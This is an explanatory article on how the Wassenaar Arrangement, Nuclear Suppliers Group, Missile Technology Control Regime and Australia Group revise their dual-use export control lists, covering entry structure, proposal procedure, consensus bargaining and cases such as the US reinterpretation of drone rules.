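# How multilateral dual-use control lists are revised and how items are decontrolled

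## What dual-use control lists are and who keeps them

A dual-use item is a good, software or technical knowledge with both civil and military uses. A thermal camera can help a fire brigade or a sniper, and a machine tool can shape parts for an airliner or a missile. Most industrial countries let their companies export these items but require a government permit, called an export licence, for those that matter most to armed forces. A control list is the list of items that need a licence.

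Governments generally agree on most of that catalogue with other states in four informal groups, called regimes, and then put the common text into their own law. The text changes often. In December 2025 the members of the broadest regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, rewrote entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment. They also deleted entries for certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they no longer thought militarily significant, according to the regime's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

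### What a licence decides and what a list describes

An exporter compares its product with the control list and, if it finds a match, applies to its national authority for a licence. A licensing officer then judges whether the product fits the entry (one numbered item on the list, with its technical description) and whether the sale should go ahead. Customs officers check again at the border. A listed product can therefore still be exported with a licence. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, expected officials to approve most applications; the system lets a state refuse when circumstances change.

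The idea behind these lists dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius sorted goods into those useful only in war, those of no use in war and those useful in both war and peace. The 1909 Declaration of London turned his classes into three common lists. But states could move goods to a stricter list without other states' consent, and during the First World War, as Evans recounts, nearly all trade became contraband.

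Modern dual-use lists rarely name products. Wassenaar's drafting guidelines, which Evans quotes, call for control parameters that industry already knows. These are measured properties, such as speed, accuracy or wavelength, with thresholds that determine whether a product needs a licence. If a list named products, a company could avoid control by renaming its product, and officials could never keep up with every manufacturer's catalogue. Intended purpose doesn't work either, because the same item has both civil and military uses. Weapons lists differ in that they rely heavily on the phrase "specially designed for military use".

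The main attraction of this approach is that an exporter can check a data sheet against a number. The drawback is that officials must keep changing the numbers as technology advances. The text also grows long, and a very exact description of a sensitive device can come close to a published blueprint. Evans argues that numbers don't make a list objective, because national experts bargain over the wording with both security and their own industries in mind. Translation can also change what a list covers. The Russian version of the Wassenaar text on unmanned aerial vehicles also covered model aircraft, so the members added a note to exclude them.

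### The four regimes

Each regime deals with a different kind of weapon and with the civil goods that could help someone build or use it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test. The Zangger Committee had already drawn up a list of equipment made specially for processing nuclear material, but the United States doubted that the list was complete, and France had no seat on the committee because it had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The new group included suppliers outside the treaty. Unlike the Zangger Committee, it now also keeps guidelines and a list for dual-use items.

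The Australia Group began in 1985, when 15 states met at the Australian embassy in Brussels in response to the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War. Its members agreed in 1990 to cover biological items too. The group had 42 countries and the European Union as participants at its June 2026 meeting (Australia Group, 2026).

Seven states set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to control missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its best-known limit is a range of 300 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms. Complete systems beyond that limit fall into the stricter of its two categories, and dual-use parts and materials fall into the other.

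The Wassenaar Arrangement, in operation since 1996, covers conventional arms and the widest range of dual-use goods, from special materials and machine tools to computers, lasers and marine equipment. This breadth makes its lists more economically important than the others. Evans points out that trade in most goods related to weapons of mass destruction is small, whereas the Wassenaar lists can cover a significant share of a country's exports.

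None of the four regimes is a treaty. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes the arrangement as a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance, and the WTO calls the arrangement's decisions politically binding. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change to a list.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page lists 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and every EU state except Cyprus. China is not a member, although it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Russia is a member and can block any proposed addition to the control list. A European Commission memorandum reproduced in KPMG (2025) attributes recent difficulty in reaching agreement to Russian conduct.

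A regime's decision binds no company until a member writes it into national law, and members do this in different ways. The EU merges the four regimes' lists into a single annex. The version in the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) applies directly in all EU member states, so Cyprus applies the Wassenaar controls even though it is not a Wassenaar member. The Commission usually updates the annex once a year, according to *Check your material master*, a guide for exporters from the software vendor AEB. It adopted the 2025 version on 8 September 2025, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 14 November.

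By common understanding, a state may add items to its own list but may not drop items that the regime has agreed. In practice, states have been less strict. Evans reported in 2014 that Russia and Ukraine treated Wassenaar's dual-use list as a reference list rather than a control list.

Governments can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they believe the buyer intends it for a weapon of mass destruction. The Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group each adopted such a "catch-all" rule between 2002 and 2004.

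### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Wassenaar took much of its method, and at first its lists, from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and four other European states founded CoCom in 1950 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It worked out of the US embassy in Paris and never published its lists. Unlike any present regime, CoCom could block individual sales. A French firm that wanted to sell a listed computer to China needed CoCom's approval as well as France's. Members argued for decades about how much the lists should cover. At its most confrontational, the United States wanted to withhold anything that would strengthen the Soviet economy, while most European members wanted to withhold only technology that contributed directly and significantly to military strength.

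CoCom no longer had a target after the Cold War ended, and in November 1993 its 17 members agreed to close it. It ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, before a successor was ready, so the members kept applying the old lists nationally. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, all from the former Eastern bloc, joined the talks on a successor in September 1995. The participants reached agreement that December in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account of its origins, the 33 founding states settled its basic document, the Initial Elements, in July 1996 and set 1 November as the start date for the new lists.

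The purpose changed along with the membership. Wassenaar's stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods through openness and restraint in transfers, and it is not directed against any state or group of states. Molnár (2026), speaking as head of its secretariat in *General Debate Statement*, said that preventing such accumulations through openness and restraint was still the aim after thirty years.

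The veto over sales also ended. Each country now decides for itself what to export, and no other country can overrule it. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* calls this national discretion. Consensus at Wassenaar therefore governs what goes on the list, but not who gets a licence.

### How to read an entry

The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps one list for munitions and one for dual-use items. The dual-use list has nine numbered categories, the fifth of which is split into two parts, telecommunications and information security. Within each category, section A covers equipment and components, B test and production equipment, C materials, D software and E technology. The latest version on its *Control Lists* page includes the December 2025 changes.

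Entry 6.A.2.a.3.f, as Evans quoted it in 2014, describes a chip for thermal imaging. The 6 stands for sensors and lasers, the A for equipment and components, and the 2 for optical sensors. The remaining letters and digits narrow this to one kind of detector array. The same entry is 6A002.a.3.f in EU and UK law.

Several conditions must hold together before a product falls under the entry:

- The array is two-dimensional, a grid rather than a single line of detectors.
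- It is not "space-qualified".
- It uses microbolometer material, which warms as it absorbs infrared light and so produces a signal.
- Its individual elements have an unfiltered response between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres.

The control parameter is the wavelength of the response, and the two figures are its limits. Without the word "unfiltered", an exporter could put a filter in front of the chip and claim that it no longer responded in that band. An array whose response falls outside the band is not covered by this entry but may be covered by another.

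Notes can affect what an entry controls as much as the main text does. ML1, the first military entry in the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), covers firearms and uses the same drafting devices as the dual-use entries. Its control parameter is calibre. ML1 covers smooth-bore weapons below 20 millimetres and other firearms of 12.7 millimetres or less, and ML2 covers the larger ones, so weapons above the ML1 limits are still controlled. Sub-items a to d divide ML1 into rifles and handguns, smooth-bore weapons, weapons that fire caseless ammunition, and accessories.

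An exclusion note, which opens with the words "does not control", removes properly deactivated firearms from ML1. A narrower note removes rifles made before 1938 from sub-item a. However, a cross-reference points to a different UK schedule, under which those rifles still need a licence, so an exporter who read only the exclusion would wrongly conclude that they don't.

ML1 also has a technical note, which defines a term for one sub-item. A "gun-mounting", for instance, is a fixture for attaching a gun to a vehicle, aircraft, vessel or structure. Terms that recur across the list have general definitions and appear in quotation marks in the text. "Digital computer", for example, means equipment that can accept data, store data or instructions, process data through a stored sequence of modifiable instructions, and provide output. Under a further technical note, replacing a fixed storage device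 counts as modifying the instructions, but physically changing the wiring does not.

Officials can still be unsure whether a real object matches an entry, and three of the regimes have handbooks to help them decide. Only the missile regime's handbook is public. Evans suspects that governments value some ambiguity in the published text because a fuller explanation could help a weapons programme.

### The three tiers

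Wassenaar members sort dual-use items into three tiers. Most items are on the basic list. The Sensitive List is a subset of items directly related to advanced conventional military capabilities, whose proliferation would significantly undermine the Arrangement's aims. The Very Sensitive List is for items "essential" to "the most advanced" of those capabilities. The members publish the selection criteria for each tier. The UK list marks the tiers in its margins, with W for a Wassenaar item, WS for a sensitive one and WVS for a very sensitive one.

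An item in any tier needs a licence. Higher tiers bring closer scrutiny and more reporting, and each state decides the details here too. Members have promised "extreme vigilance" in licensing very sensitive items, according to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, a US Commerce Department guide for exporters archived in 2008. US rules at that time let exporters ship many listed goods without an individual licence under standing exceptions. The department withdrew five of those exceptions for very sensitive items, apart from limited cases involving the European Union, Japan and Canada. It also required companies to report exports of sensitive items to countries outside Wassenaar.

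## How a proposal becomes a change to the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar lists change once a year. A member state submits a proposal in the first months of the year, national technical experts negotiate the wording in the Experts Group, and the Plenary, the annual meeting of all members, adopts the result in December. The idea behind a proposal can originate a year before the proposal is submitted.

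### Who has the idea and who submits it

According to Evans, proposals to add items often start in defence ministries, and proposals to delete them often start with companies. A ministry may see that a new technology falls outside the list, while companies complain when their products need a licence and their foreign competitors' products do not. Most proposals, however, amend an existing entry because the technology has changed or the wording confuses people. A licensing officer may notice, for example, that companies keep misreading an entry.

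Only a state or a group of states can submit a proposal, because the arrangement's members are states and each must apply the agreed text through its own law. A company that wants a change must therefore first persuade a government. That government then considers whether anyone has proposed the change before and, if so, why it failed. It also considers how the new wording would affect industry in other member states, whose governments must also agree. Timing matters too, because a member that is unhappy with another part of the arrangement may be refusing every change that year.

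In the United States, companies have long put forward ideas through technical advisory committees, panels of industry and government experts that advise the Commerce Department on control parameters. *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730*, a regulation of the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, lets producers request a committee of their own. They must show that a substantial part of their industry wants one (30% of an item's US producers is enough) and that technical or licensing questions make the item hard to evaluate.

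The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (2012) list industry's suggestions for the 2013 Wassenaar round. Industry wanted to delete the controls on magnetic tape recorders because hard drives were replacing them, and a control on one kind of software because it believed no such software existed. It also wanted to delete the main entry on high-performance computers. The working group that proposed this last deletion expected political resistance and prepared a higher performance limit as a fallback, but thought it was important to start the discussion.

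A proposal on flight-control software and technology took longer. An industry working group under the Transportation and Related Equipment Technical Advisory Committee drafted it in 2011. The United States submitted it for the spring 2012 session, where it received only brief comments. US officials then went through the text with interested delegations, which passed it to their own experts. The industry group remained available to answer questions at the autumn meeting.

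This route has narrowed since 2025. The committees' public sessions lasted for hours as recently as June 2025, but by mid-September the last five had each lasted less than a minute, with every line muted, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). Matthew Borman, a former senior official at the bureau, told the publication that open sessions had brought in the views of companies without a committee seat. Felice Laird, a trade consultant who had spoken at the sessions, was less sure of their value, partly because the bureau's leaders rarely attended.

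An older version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page lists six committees and marks every meeting from October 2025 onwards as cancelled. The current page lists two committees, one for emerging technology and one for deregulation, and no scheduled meetings. The US House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would require eight committees. Companies may still approach the Commerce Department directly, but industry lawyers told Export Compliance Daily that they struggled to get guidance by phone or email.

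### The proposal form

The submitting state fills in a form with thirteen sections. The first four give the country, a title, the current text of the entry and the proposed text. The title is often the item's everyday name, which may not appear in the list. The fifth section, on background, gives a reason for the change that the state thinks the other states will accept, and the sixth gives the technical justification.

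The next four sections take up the arrangement's published criteria for listing an item. They ask:

- whether the item is a major or key element of a military capability
- whether buyers can get it from states outside the arrangement (foreign availability)
- whether governments can in practice control its export (controllability)
- whether another regime already controls it.

The last three sections cover the consequential changes that other entries would need, a proposed review date and any other information.

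Expertise France's *Updating the control lists*, a training script with examples up to 2019, describes drafting guidelines on the structure of entries, types of note, definitions, references to standards and units of measure. Delegates work only in English.

The content of the technical justification depends on whether the state wants to tighten or loosen controls. A state that wants tighter controls usually describes a threat. Evans quotes the justification from a 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, which produce their beam inside an optical fibre. It began with the lasers' low weight, small size and high efficiency, which allowed them to run on batteries. The proposing state argued that these properties made it possible to build a credible dazzle weapon that one person could carry. The weapon would affect soldiers looking through magnifying sights or image intensifiers more strongly and at longer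 range. Even for the unaided eye, the hazard would extend from hundreds of metres to kilometres at the powers then available. In the quoted passage, the state bases its argument on what the technology made possible and cites no case of anyone having built such a weapon.

A state that wants to loosen the control on an item usually argues that the current entry fails one of the listing criteria. Evans thinks delegates in the debate over satellites probably pointed to similar products from countries outside the arrangement.

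### The calendar

The main accounts of the procedure agree on the order of events but not on the dates. Evans puts the first Experts Group meeting in June, while Expertise France puts it in April. Two confidential cables from the US mission in Vienna, which WikiLeaks published, also point to the spring. One from October 2008 mentions a spring meeting without giving its date, and one from May 2009 dates that year's meeting to 30 March–9 April.

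| Stage | Evans | US cables, 2008–09 | Expertise France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Early March | Mid-February | Start of the year |
| First formal meeting | June | 30 March–9 April 2009 | April |
| Informal talks | Over the summer | 15–25 June 2009 | June |
| Second formal meeting | Autumn | 15–26 September 2008 | September |
| Adoption | Plenary | December Plenary | December Plenary |

The cables are the best evidence on dates, since diplomats wrote them within a month of the meetings. US advisory committee minutes from 2012 also refer to a spring session, summer meetings and an autumn meeting. The three sessions in the cables, at about two weeks each, add up to the six weeks of discussion a year that Evans himself reports. June is therefore more likely the month of the informal talks than of the first formal meeting.

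Before the first meeting, a state posts its proposal on a secure information system, and other governments start to work out their positions. Delegations may also circulate "non-papers", which raise a question or suggest an idea without formally proposing a change. Meanwhile, the Secretariat, the arrangement's small permanent staff in Vienna, compiles earlier changes to the same part of the list and the reasons for them.

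At the first formal meeting, the Experts Group sorts the proposals, quickly agrees on the easy ones and sends the harder ones to technical working groups. In spring 2009 the Italian chair worked through the agenda each morning and left most of the afternoon for these groups and other informal meetings. The encryption group considered five national proposals and chose a US draft as the basis for further negotiation. In the group on low-light sensors, Japan had asked how to treat a camera that contains a controlled chip, and other members offered examples from their own national rules. Germany agreed to revise its proposal after hearing the others' views.

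The meeting ends with a poll of each state's position on each proposal. A state that isn't ready to agree can enter a reserve, or a "study reserve" if it needs more time to examine the text. A single reserve prevents agreement. The experts agreed on 15 proposals in spring 2009, which US diplomats called a record for a spring meeting.

The informal talks are small. According to a US cable from July 2009, only 13 states attended any part of the June 2009 session, and they discussed 13 topics. The working groups report their results to the autumn meeting, and governments also negotiate directly with each other over the summer.

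The Experts Group reaches most of its agreements at the second formal meeting. In 2008, it agreed on 39 of the year's 52 changes at that meeting, which was held in autumn. These agreements are conditional because the group can only recommend changes. Its recommendations go through the General Working Group, which handles policy, and then to the Plenary.

According to the US government in the Federal Register (2015), the last step is for the December Plenary to approve the proposals that have reached consensus, after which members should implement them as soon as possible. The Plenary still meets in December, most recently on 4–5 December 2024 and 3–4 December 2025. Members must still write the changes into national law, which can take most of another year.

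The experts sometimes try to get a change adopted without waiting for the next December Plenary. In 2008 they were still weighing a new control text and a limited exemption for satellite navigation receivers, and asked the Plenary for a mandate to reach agreement by the following spring. The Plenary could then have adopted the result under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a member objects by a deadline. That would have let members put the new wording into law together with the changes from the previous December.

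If the experts can't agree, they either drop the proposal or carry it over. In 2008 they carried over proposals on coordinate measuring machines, which check the dimensions of manufactured parts, and on systems for detecting divers. Both subjects were on the agenda again in June 2009. Evans reports an unspoken rule that a proposal can stay under discussion for only three years, after which its sponsor must withdraw it and can submit only a reformulated version.

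Estimates of the number of proposals per year differ. Evans gives about 60 in an average year, close to the 53 national proposals the US diplomats counted in spring 2009. Expertise France gives about 100. The number may have grown, but Expertise France's figure also includes editorial changes, and in 2009 the chair handled most of those in a separate paper.

### How consensus shapes the text

At the second formal meeting, a proposal passes only if no state present maintains a reserve. The sponsor therefore needs a text that every other delegation can accept, and usually has to make concessions to get one. Evans describes the summer talks as a search for control parameters, and values for them, that satisfy every state.

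The 2008 cable illustrates the bargaining well, though only from the viewpoint of one delegation, which was pleased with its results. Germany wanted to decontrol certain parts made of composite materials. The United States made a counter-proposal, and the experts settled on a decontrol with much clearer boundaries. Japan withdrew a proposal on masks used in chipmaking after another US counter-proposal. In a third case, the United States dropped its own text in favour of a Japanese counter-proposal. US delegates also supplied wording that saved a British proposal on explosives detectors, partly because helping other delegations built goodwill for US proposals.

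Delegations with more staff and expertise do well in these negotiations. The United States won agreement on 15 of its 17 proposals in 2008 and sponsored 10 of the 15 agreed in spring 2009. Many members take little part. Only 31 of the 40 member states attended any part of the autumn 2008 meeting, and New Zealand sent delegates in 2009 for the first time since 2004. Consensus in the Experts Group often means that nobody in the room objects, which is weaker than active support from every member.

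A state can delay a change for reasons that have little to do with its merits. When the United States adopted Japan's counter-proposal in 2008, Russia could not join the consensus at once because its delegation had instructions to support the US text but none on the Japanese one. US diplomats expected the Russian delegation to receive new instructions within weeks.

The satellite navigation text took longer. France, Germany and Italy wanted to keep their options open for Galileo, the European system then under development, while the United States, Russia and Britain wanted the same rules for every system. In spring 2009, a French paper and presentations that eased US worries about Galileo's encryption led to a compromise. The new text treated all systems equally and no longer named the American and Russian ones. Every state except Russia accepted it. The Russian delegates insisted that they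 could not evaluate the wording before autumn, and the US diplomats could not tell whether Russia was being inflexible or its delegation had not expected an agreement.

States sometimes veto a proposal for reasons unrelated to the item. According to Evans, several have vetoed every list change in a given year to make a wider political point.

The possibility of a veto also affects how members treat each other. In 2009 Russia submitted two papers, three weeks late, on rewriting the first entries of the munitions list, and its expert missed the week when the subject was on the agenda. The chair put off any formal proposal until 2010. But the US diplomats warned their government not to dismiss the papers or even handle them carelessly, because Russia might respond by blocking the group's other work.

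### The case for and against consensus

The main argument for consensus is that nobody can force a Wassenaar member to apply a control. If a majority could add an item over the objections of three states that make it, those three might well keep exporting it freely, and buyers would turn to them. Companies in the other states would lose sales, and the item would remain just as easy to get. Under consensus, every government has at least accepted the text it is supposed to apply.

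Exporters worry about small differences of this kind. In February 2013 the chemicals company DuPont told a US advisory committee on materials that it might lose sales in Mexico if the United States was slow to update its rules once Mexico joined the Australia Group. Licences for the products were relatively easy to get, but DuPont was concerned that competitors able to respond even slightly faster would take the orders.

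Agreeing on the text by consensus removes one cause of uneven controls, but members may still apply a control differently. Each decides for itself which exports to license, and some have treated the dual-use list as no more than a reference.

The main argument against consensus is that a single government can keep the list out of date. It can block an addition, which leaves a new military technology uncontrolled, or a deletion, which leaves exporters applying for licences that no longer serve a purpose. The blocking state need not give a technical reason, and it may be one of the countries whose military programmes worry the other members.

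The record for 2008 supports the defenders. The experts agreed on 52 changes that year, including a complete rewrite of the munitions entry on naval vessels, which Russia, Italy and Germany had strongly opposed at first. But this success depended on governments leaving the work to their experts. US diplomats credited the head of the Russian delegation with shielding the group from political interference from Moscow, and were unsure what would happen after he left. The vetoes since 2022 have shown how much the process depends on governments not interfering.

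Majority voting would stop a single state from blocking a change, but it would also bring back the problem of outvoted members ignoring the result. Majority voting looks better when the other members no longer trust the blocking state to apply the controls, because they lose little by going ahead without it.

### What outsiders cannot see

In a description of the arrangement written for the WTO, the Wassenaar Secretariat states that members keep their deliberations "in strict confidence". The arrangement publishes the current lists, an annual summary of changes and a short statement from the Plenary chair. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) mentions new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal alloy powders for 3D printing, but does not name the states that proposed them or give the limits those states first asked for. The 2025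 statement gives a reason for two deletions, a loss of military significance, but only in a single phrase.

Outsiders therefore see the changes that passed and almost nothing of those that failed. They can't work out what share of proposals succeeds, how often a given state blocks one, or whether an old limit remains because members still think it right or because one of them refused to change it. Some of this information is in the technical working groups' reports, which are restricted. Most of the detail about negotiations in this section comes from leaked cables that are more than fifteen years old and reflect what one government thought worth reporting.

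Members sometimes record part of an agreement outside the list. The 2009 compromise on satellite navigation included two statements for the Experts Group chair's report. One recorded the members' shared view that the decryption algorithms for Galileo's restricted government service were specially designed for government use. An exporter that had only the published entry would not have known how governments had agreed to read it.

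National consultations are partly closed as well. Members of the US advisory committees must keep internal deliberations confidential. When the emerging technology committee met in June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) closed the part of the meeting about list changes still under consideration.

Secrecy helps the negotiations because delegates can change position without publicly backing down and can discuss military weaknesses they would not want to reveal. Some governments apply it strictly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that when technical experts from different regimes began to meet about overlaps between their lists, some members resisted on the principle that nobody should discuss a regime's business with non-members.

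## How the missile, nuclear and chemical-biological regimes revise their lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group also need consensus to change their lists, but they handle far fewer proposals than Wassenaar. Evans reported in 2014 that most of them dealt with no more than a few proposals a year, and that some lists had gone decades with only occasional changes. None of the three has an independent secretariat, so a member government circulates the documents: Japan for the nuclear group, France for the missile regime and Australia for the chemical and biological one.

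### The nuclear review of 2010 to 2013

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. The Trigger List covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactor parts and gas centrifuges. A state without nuclear weapons can generally buy them only if it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear activities. The Dual-Use List covers industrial goods, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers, that could also help a state make nuclear fuel or weapons (Reitmann, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025).

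By 2010 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List had changed little since the 1970s, and its Dual-Use List had changed little since the 1990s. Members had amended single entries as problems came up, but had never reviewed the lists systematically. The group was inactive between 1978 and 1991, according to its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

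Technical experts pushed for a full review. In 2009 a working group on isotopes and enrichment technology pointed out that some control parameters were no longer relevant. The 2010 Plenary in Christchurch agreed to review both lists in full, and the review took three years. Experts held nine formal sessions of about a week each, with smaller informal meetings and online discussions in between.

They also introduced the group's first standard proposal form. It resembles Wassenaar's but, as Evans describes it, has no separate question about foreign availability. It includes questions about the item's non-nuclear uses and how the change would affect that trade. States had to support their rationale with outside scientific evidence. They cited new technology, loopholes that enforcement officers had found, or intelligence that a country was seeking equipment not on the list.

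Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group submitted about 120 proposals, most to amend entries, some to add them and only a few to delete them. They agreed on 54 changes and adopted 28 of these at the final Plenary in Prague, according to the group's public statement (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2013). Wassenaar's experts had agreed on almost as many changes in 2008 alone.

The review removed few products from control. Evans reports that members wanted the lists to stay "non-proliferation proof" and thought licensing officers could take economic harm into account when deciding on individual sales. They removed a control only when the listing itself, rather than the licensing of the item, burdened industry. Some states had substantial commercial interests in the items, but these never prevented members from settling a proposal.

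This reasoning makes sense for a list that affects little trade. An exporter of a few specialised pumps a year can cope with some unnecessary licence applications, while wrongly deleting an entry could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Wassenaar could hardly treat computers the same way, because an old performance limit would soon cover ordinary office machines.

Review has since become yearly, though on a much smaller scale. Participants had told Evans that it would continue, but the 2013 public statement did not mention this. The Prague Plenary did, however, create a permanent Technical Experts Group. Formally, this group meets as needed and takes up questions from the Consultative Group, which handles policy between Plenaries. These may include whether an entry should be removed or a parameter has become obsolete. In practice, according to Reitmann, the experts meet back to back with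 the Consultative Group, which meets at least twice a year. They mainly draft entries for new technologies, but also discuss dropping controls on items that have become too widely available to control.

According to a Nuclear Suppliers Group presentation (2026), the group publishes any agreed changes after each annual Plenary and sends a consolidated set to the IAEA every three years. The IAEA published the latest set in April 2026. Each member can act on the changes when the group publishes them or wait for the IAEA version.

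Recent changes to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists are narrow. In 2025 members adjusted the entry on turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by expanding it through a turbine. They decreased the outlet temperature range to match actual operating temperatures and added helium. In 2023 they rewrote the entry on platinised catalysts, which help to produce heavy water for reactors. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* counts this as a reduction in scope, but the group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) suggests a more mixed result. The new wording limits the entry to "wet-proofed" catalysts but adds catalysts for upgrading heavy water.

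The members, who include Russia, could not agree on a public statement after their 2022 or 2023 Plenaries. They still agreed on the 2023 list changes, so political disputes in this group do not always stop the technical work.

### The missile regime and large drones

The missile regime's technical experts meet at the annual Plenary, usually in autumn, and sometimes once more between Plenaries. The extra meeting requires a member to volunteer as host. Under rules that Evans dates to 2002 and 2003, the offer should be made by mid-December, and the members decide in January whether to go ahead. The extra meeting's agenda can include only unfinished business from the last Plenary and new proposals that arrive at least six weeks before the meeting.

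Members submit between a few and a dozen proposals a year, usually because a technical advance has made missiles or drones more capable. The experts spend much of their time on general technical discussion, whereas Wassenaar's Experts Group works almost entirely on proposals. The chair asks each member for its position on each proposal: support, study reserve or reserve. The last two mean the same as at Wassenaar. A proposal goes to the Plenary only if every member can accept it.

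A proposal that has not reached consensus after two years of discussion cannot be reintroduced. Evans likens this to Wassenaar's three-year rule, which does allow a reformulated version. A time limit keeps hopeless proposals off the agenda, but it also favours objectors, who can defeat a proposal by waiting for the limit to expire.

The dispute over large drones shows what a determined member can do when it cannot change the text. The regime first covered missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and members later extended it to all uncrewed aircraft able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres fall into Category I, the stricter category. Members have agreed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to these exports, which they should set aside only rarely. They judge most Category II exports case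 by case.

The limit applies regardless of an aircraft's speed or whether it comes back. A slow surveillance drone that returns to its base therefore falls into the same category as a ballistic missile if it can carry enough weight far enough. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, all made by US companies, among the aircraft affected.

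The United States proposed a change to the other members in March 2018. *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that two years of talks ended without agreement. If members applied their own time limit, the United States could not have made the same proposal again.

On 24 July 2020 the US government announced that it would unilaterally treat a "carefully selected subset" of Category I drones, those that cannot fly faster than 800 kilometres per hour, as Category II. The drones still needed a licence, but officials no longer presumed they would refuse it. The Commerce Department wrote the change into its licensing rules in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

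As the State Department's assistant secretary responsible for non-proliferation, Ford (2020) set out the official case in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, presenting the policy as a national way of applying the presumption of denial. A related text, New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, explicitly links the policy to the failed talks. The policy largely followed the structure of the US proposal but relied on the discretion that the regime's guidelines leave to each member. In a statement quoted by the defence publisher Janes, the US government invited the other members to adopt the same standard.

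Even with that discretion, a standing policy for a whole class of drones is hard to reconcile with exceptions on "rare occasions". The policy also gave the United States most of what the other members had declined to accept, without any change to the list.

On 3 January 2025 President Biden issued a memorandum that loosened Category I policy for "certain partners with strong export control systems", according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls* (2025). It covered military missiles and space-launch vehicles as well as drones. On 15 September the State Department announced that it would review exports of certain drones as if they were fighter aircraft rather than missiles. The presumption of denial therefore no longer applied to them, according to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

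The 2020 policy relied on a drone's top speed, so another government could check the figure and copy the rule. Comparing drones with fighter aircraft leaves more to the exporting state's judgement, so other members will find it harder to predict which sales the United States will approve.

Commercial competition was one reason for the September change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports that an unnamed US official told Reuters the policy would make the United States "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. CSIS regards selected exports of US missiles and drones as useful to security and calls for more radical reform of the presumption of denial. The risk is that other members will reinterpret the limit for the systems their own companies make, which would weaken the common control without any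 change to the written text.

### The Australia Group and the chemical weapons treaty

The Australia Group has the least formal procedure of the four regimes. When Evans described it in 2014, it had no standard proposal process and no permanent technical groups. It set up advisory bodies as needed, for example on synthetic biology, and its experts met once a year during the Plenary. The number of proposals ranged from none to just under a dozen. Australia circulated them, and members first discussed them at a meeting between Plenaries. That meeting now usually takes place in January or February, a few months before the summer Plenary.

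Much of the bargaining happens before a state submits a proposal. Evans gives the example of a proposal on micro-reactors, very small vessels for chemical reactions. A state that discusses its idea with another government may learn that it must also consider how chemical companies use the reactors, how many the market can supply and how quickly the technology is improving. Some delegations also bring industry representatives to the expert meetings.

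The group has since written "Factors for Consideration" to guide its experts' discussions on whether to add, change or remove an item. Members updated these at their 2024 Plenary, according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2024). The group describes the factors as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

For chemicals, the group also has to take account of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans chemical weapons and has its own lists, called schedules, of toxic chemicals and their precursors. According to Evans, the group generally prefers to let the treaty's members act first and then adjusts its own lists to match. If the treaty's members cannot agree and the matter is urgent, the group will probably try to reach consensus among its own members.

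The reason for this order is political. While states were negotiating the convention, developing countries worried that the Australia Group's controls would obstruct normal trade in chemicals. The treaty now requires its members to avoid hampering each other's economic and technological development. A control that follows the treaty's schedules is easier to defend against that complaint than one chosen by a smaller group of exporters.

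Recent changes have mostly added items. The Australia Group already controlled automated nucleic acid synthesisers, machines that build strands of DNA or RNA, if they could produce continuous strands of more than 1,500 units with an error rate below 5%. In 2021 it added software for these machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. Members discussed the addition at an online meeting that May and later adopted it by a silence procedure, according to the US rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Commerce Control List Expansion of Controls on Certain Biological Equipment Software* (2021).

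In 2023 members added dipropylamine, a chemical used to make some of the precursors already controlled. They also added a minimum detection limit to the entry on toxic gas monitors, the kind of change that normally narrows a control.

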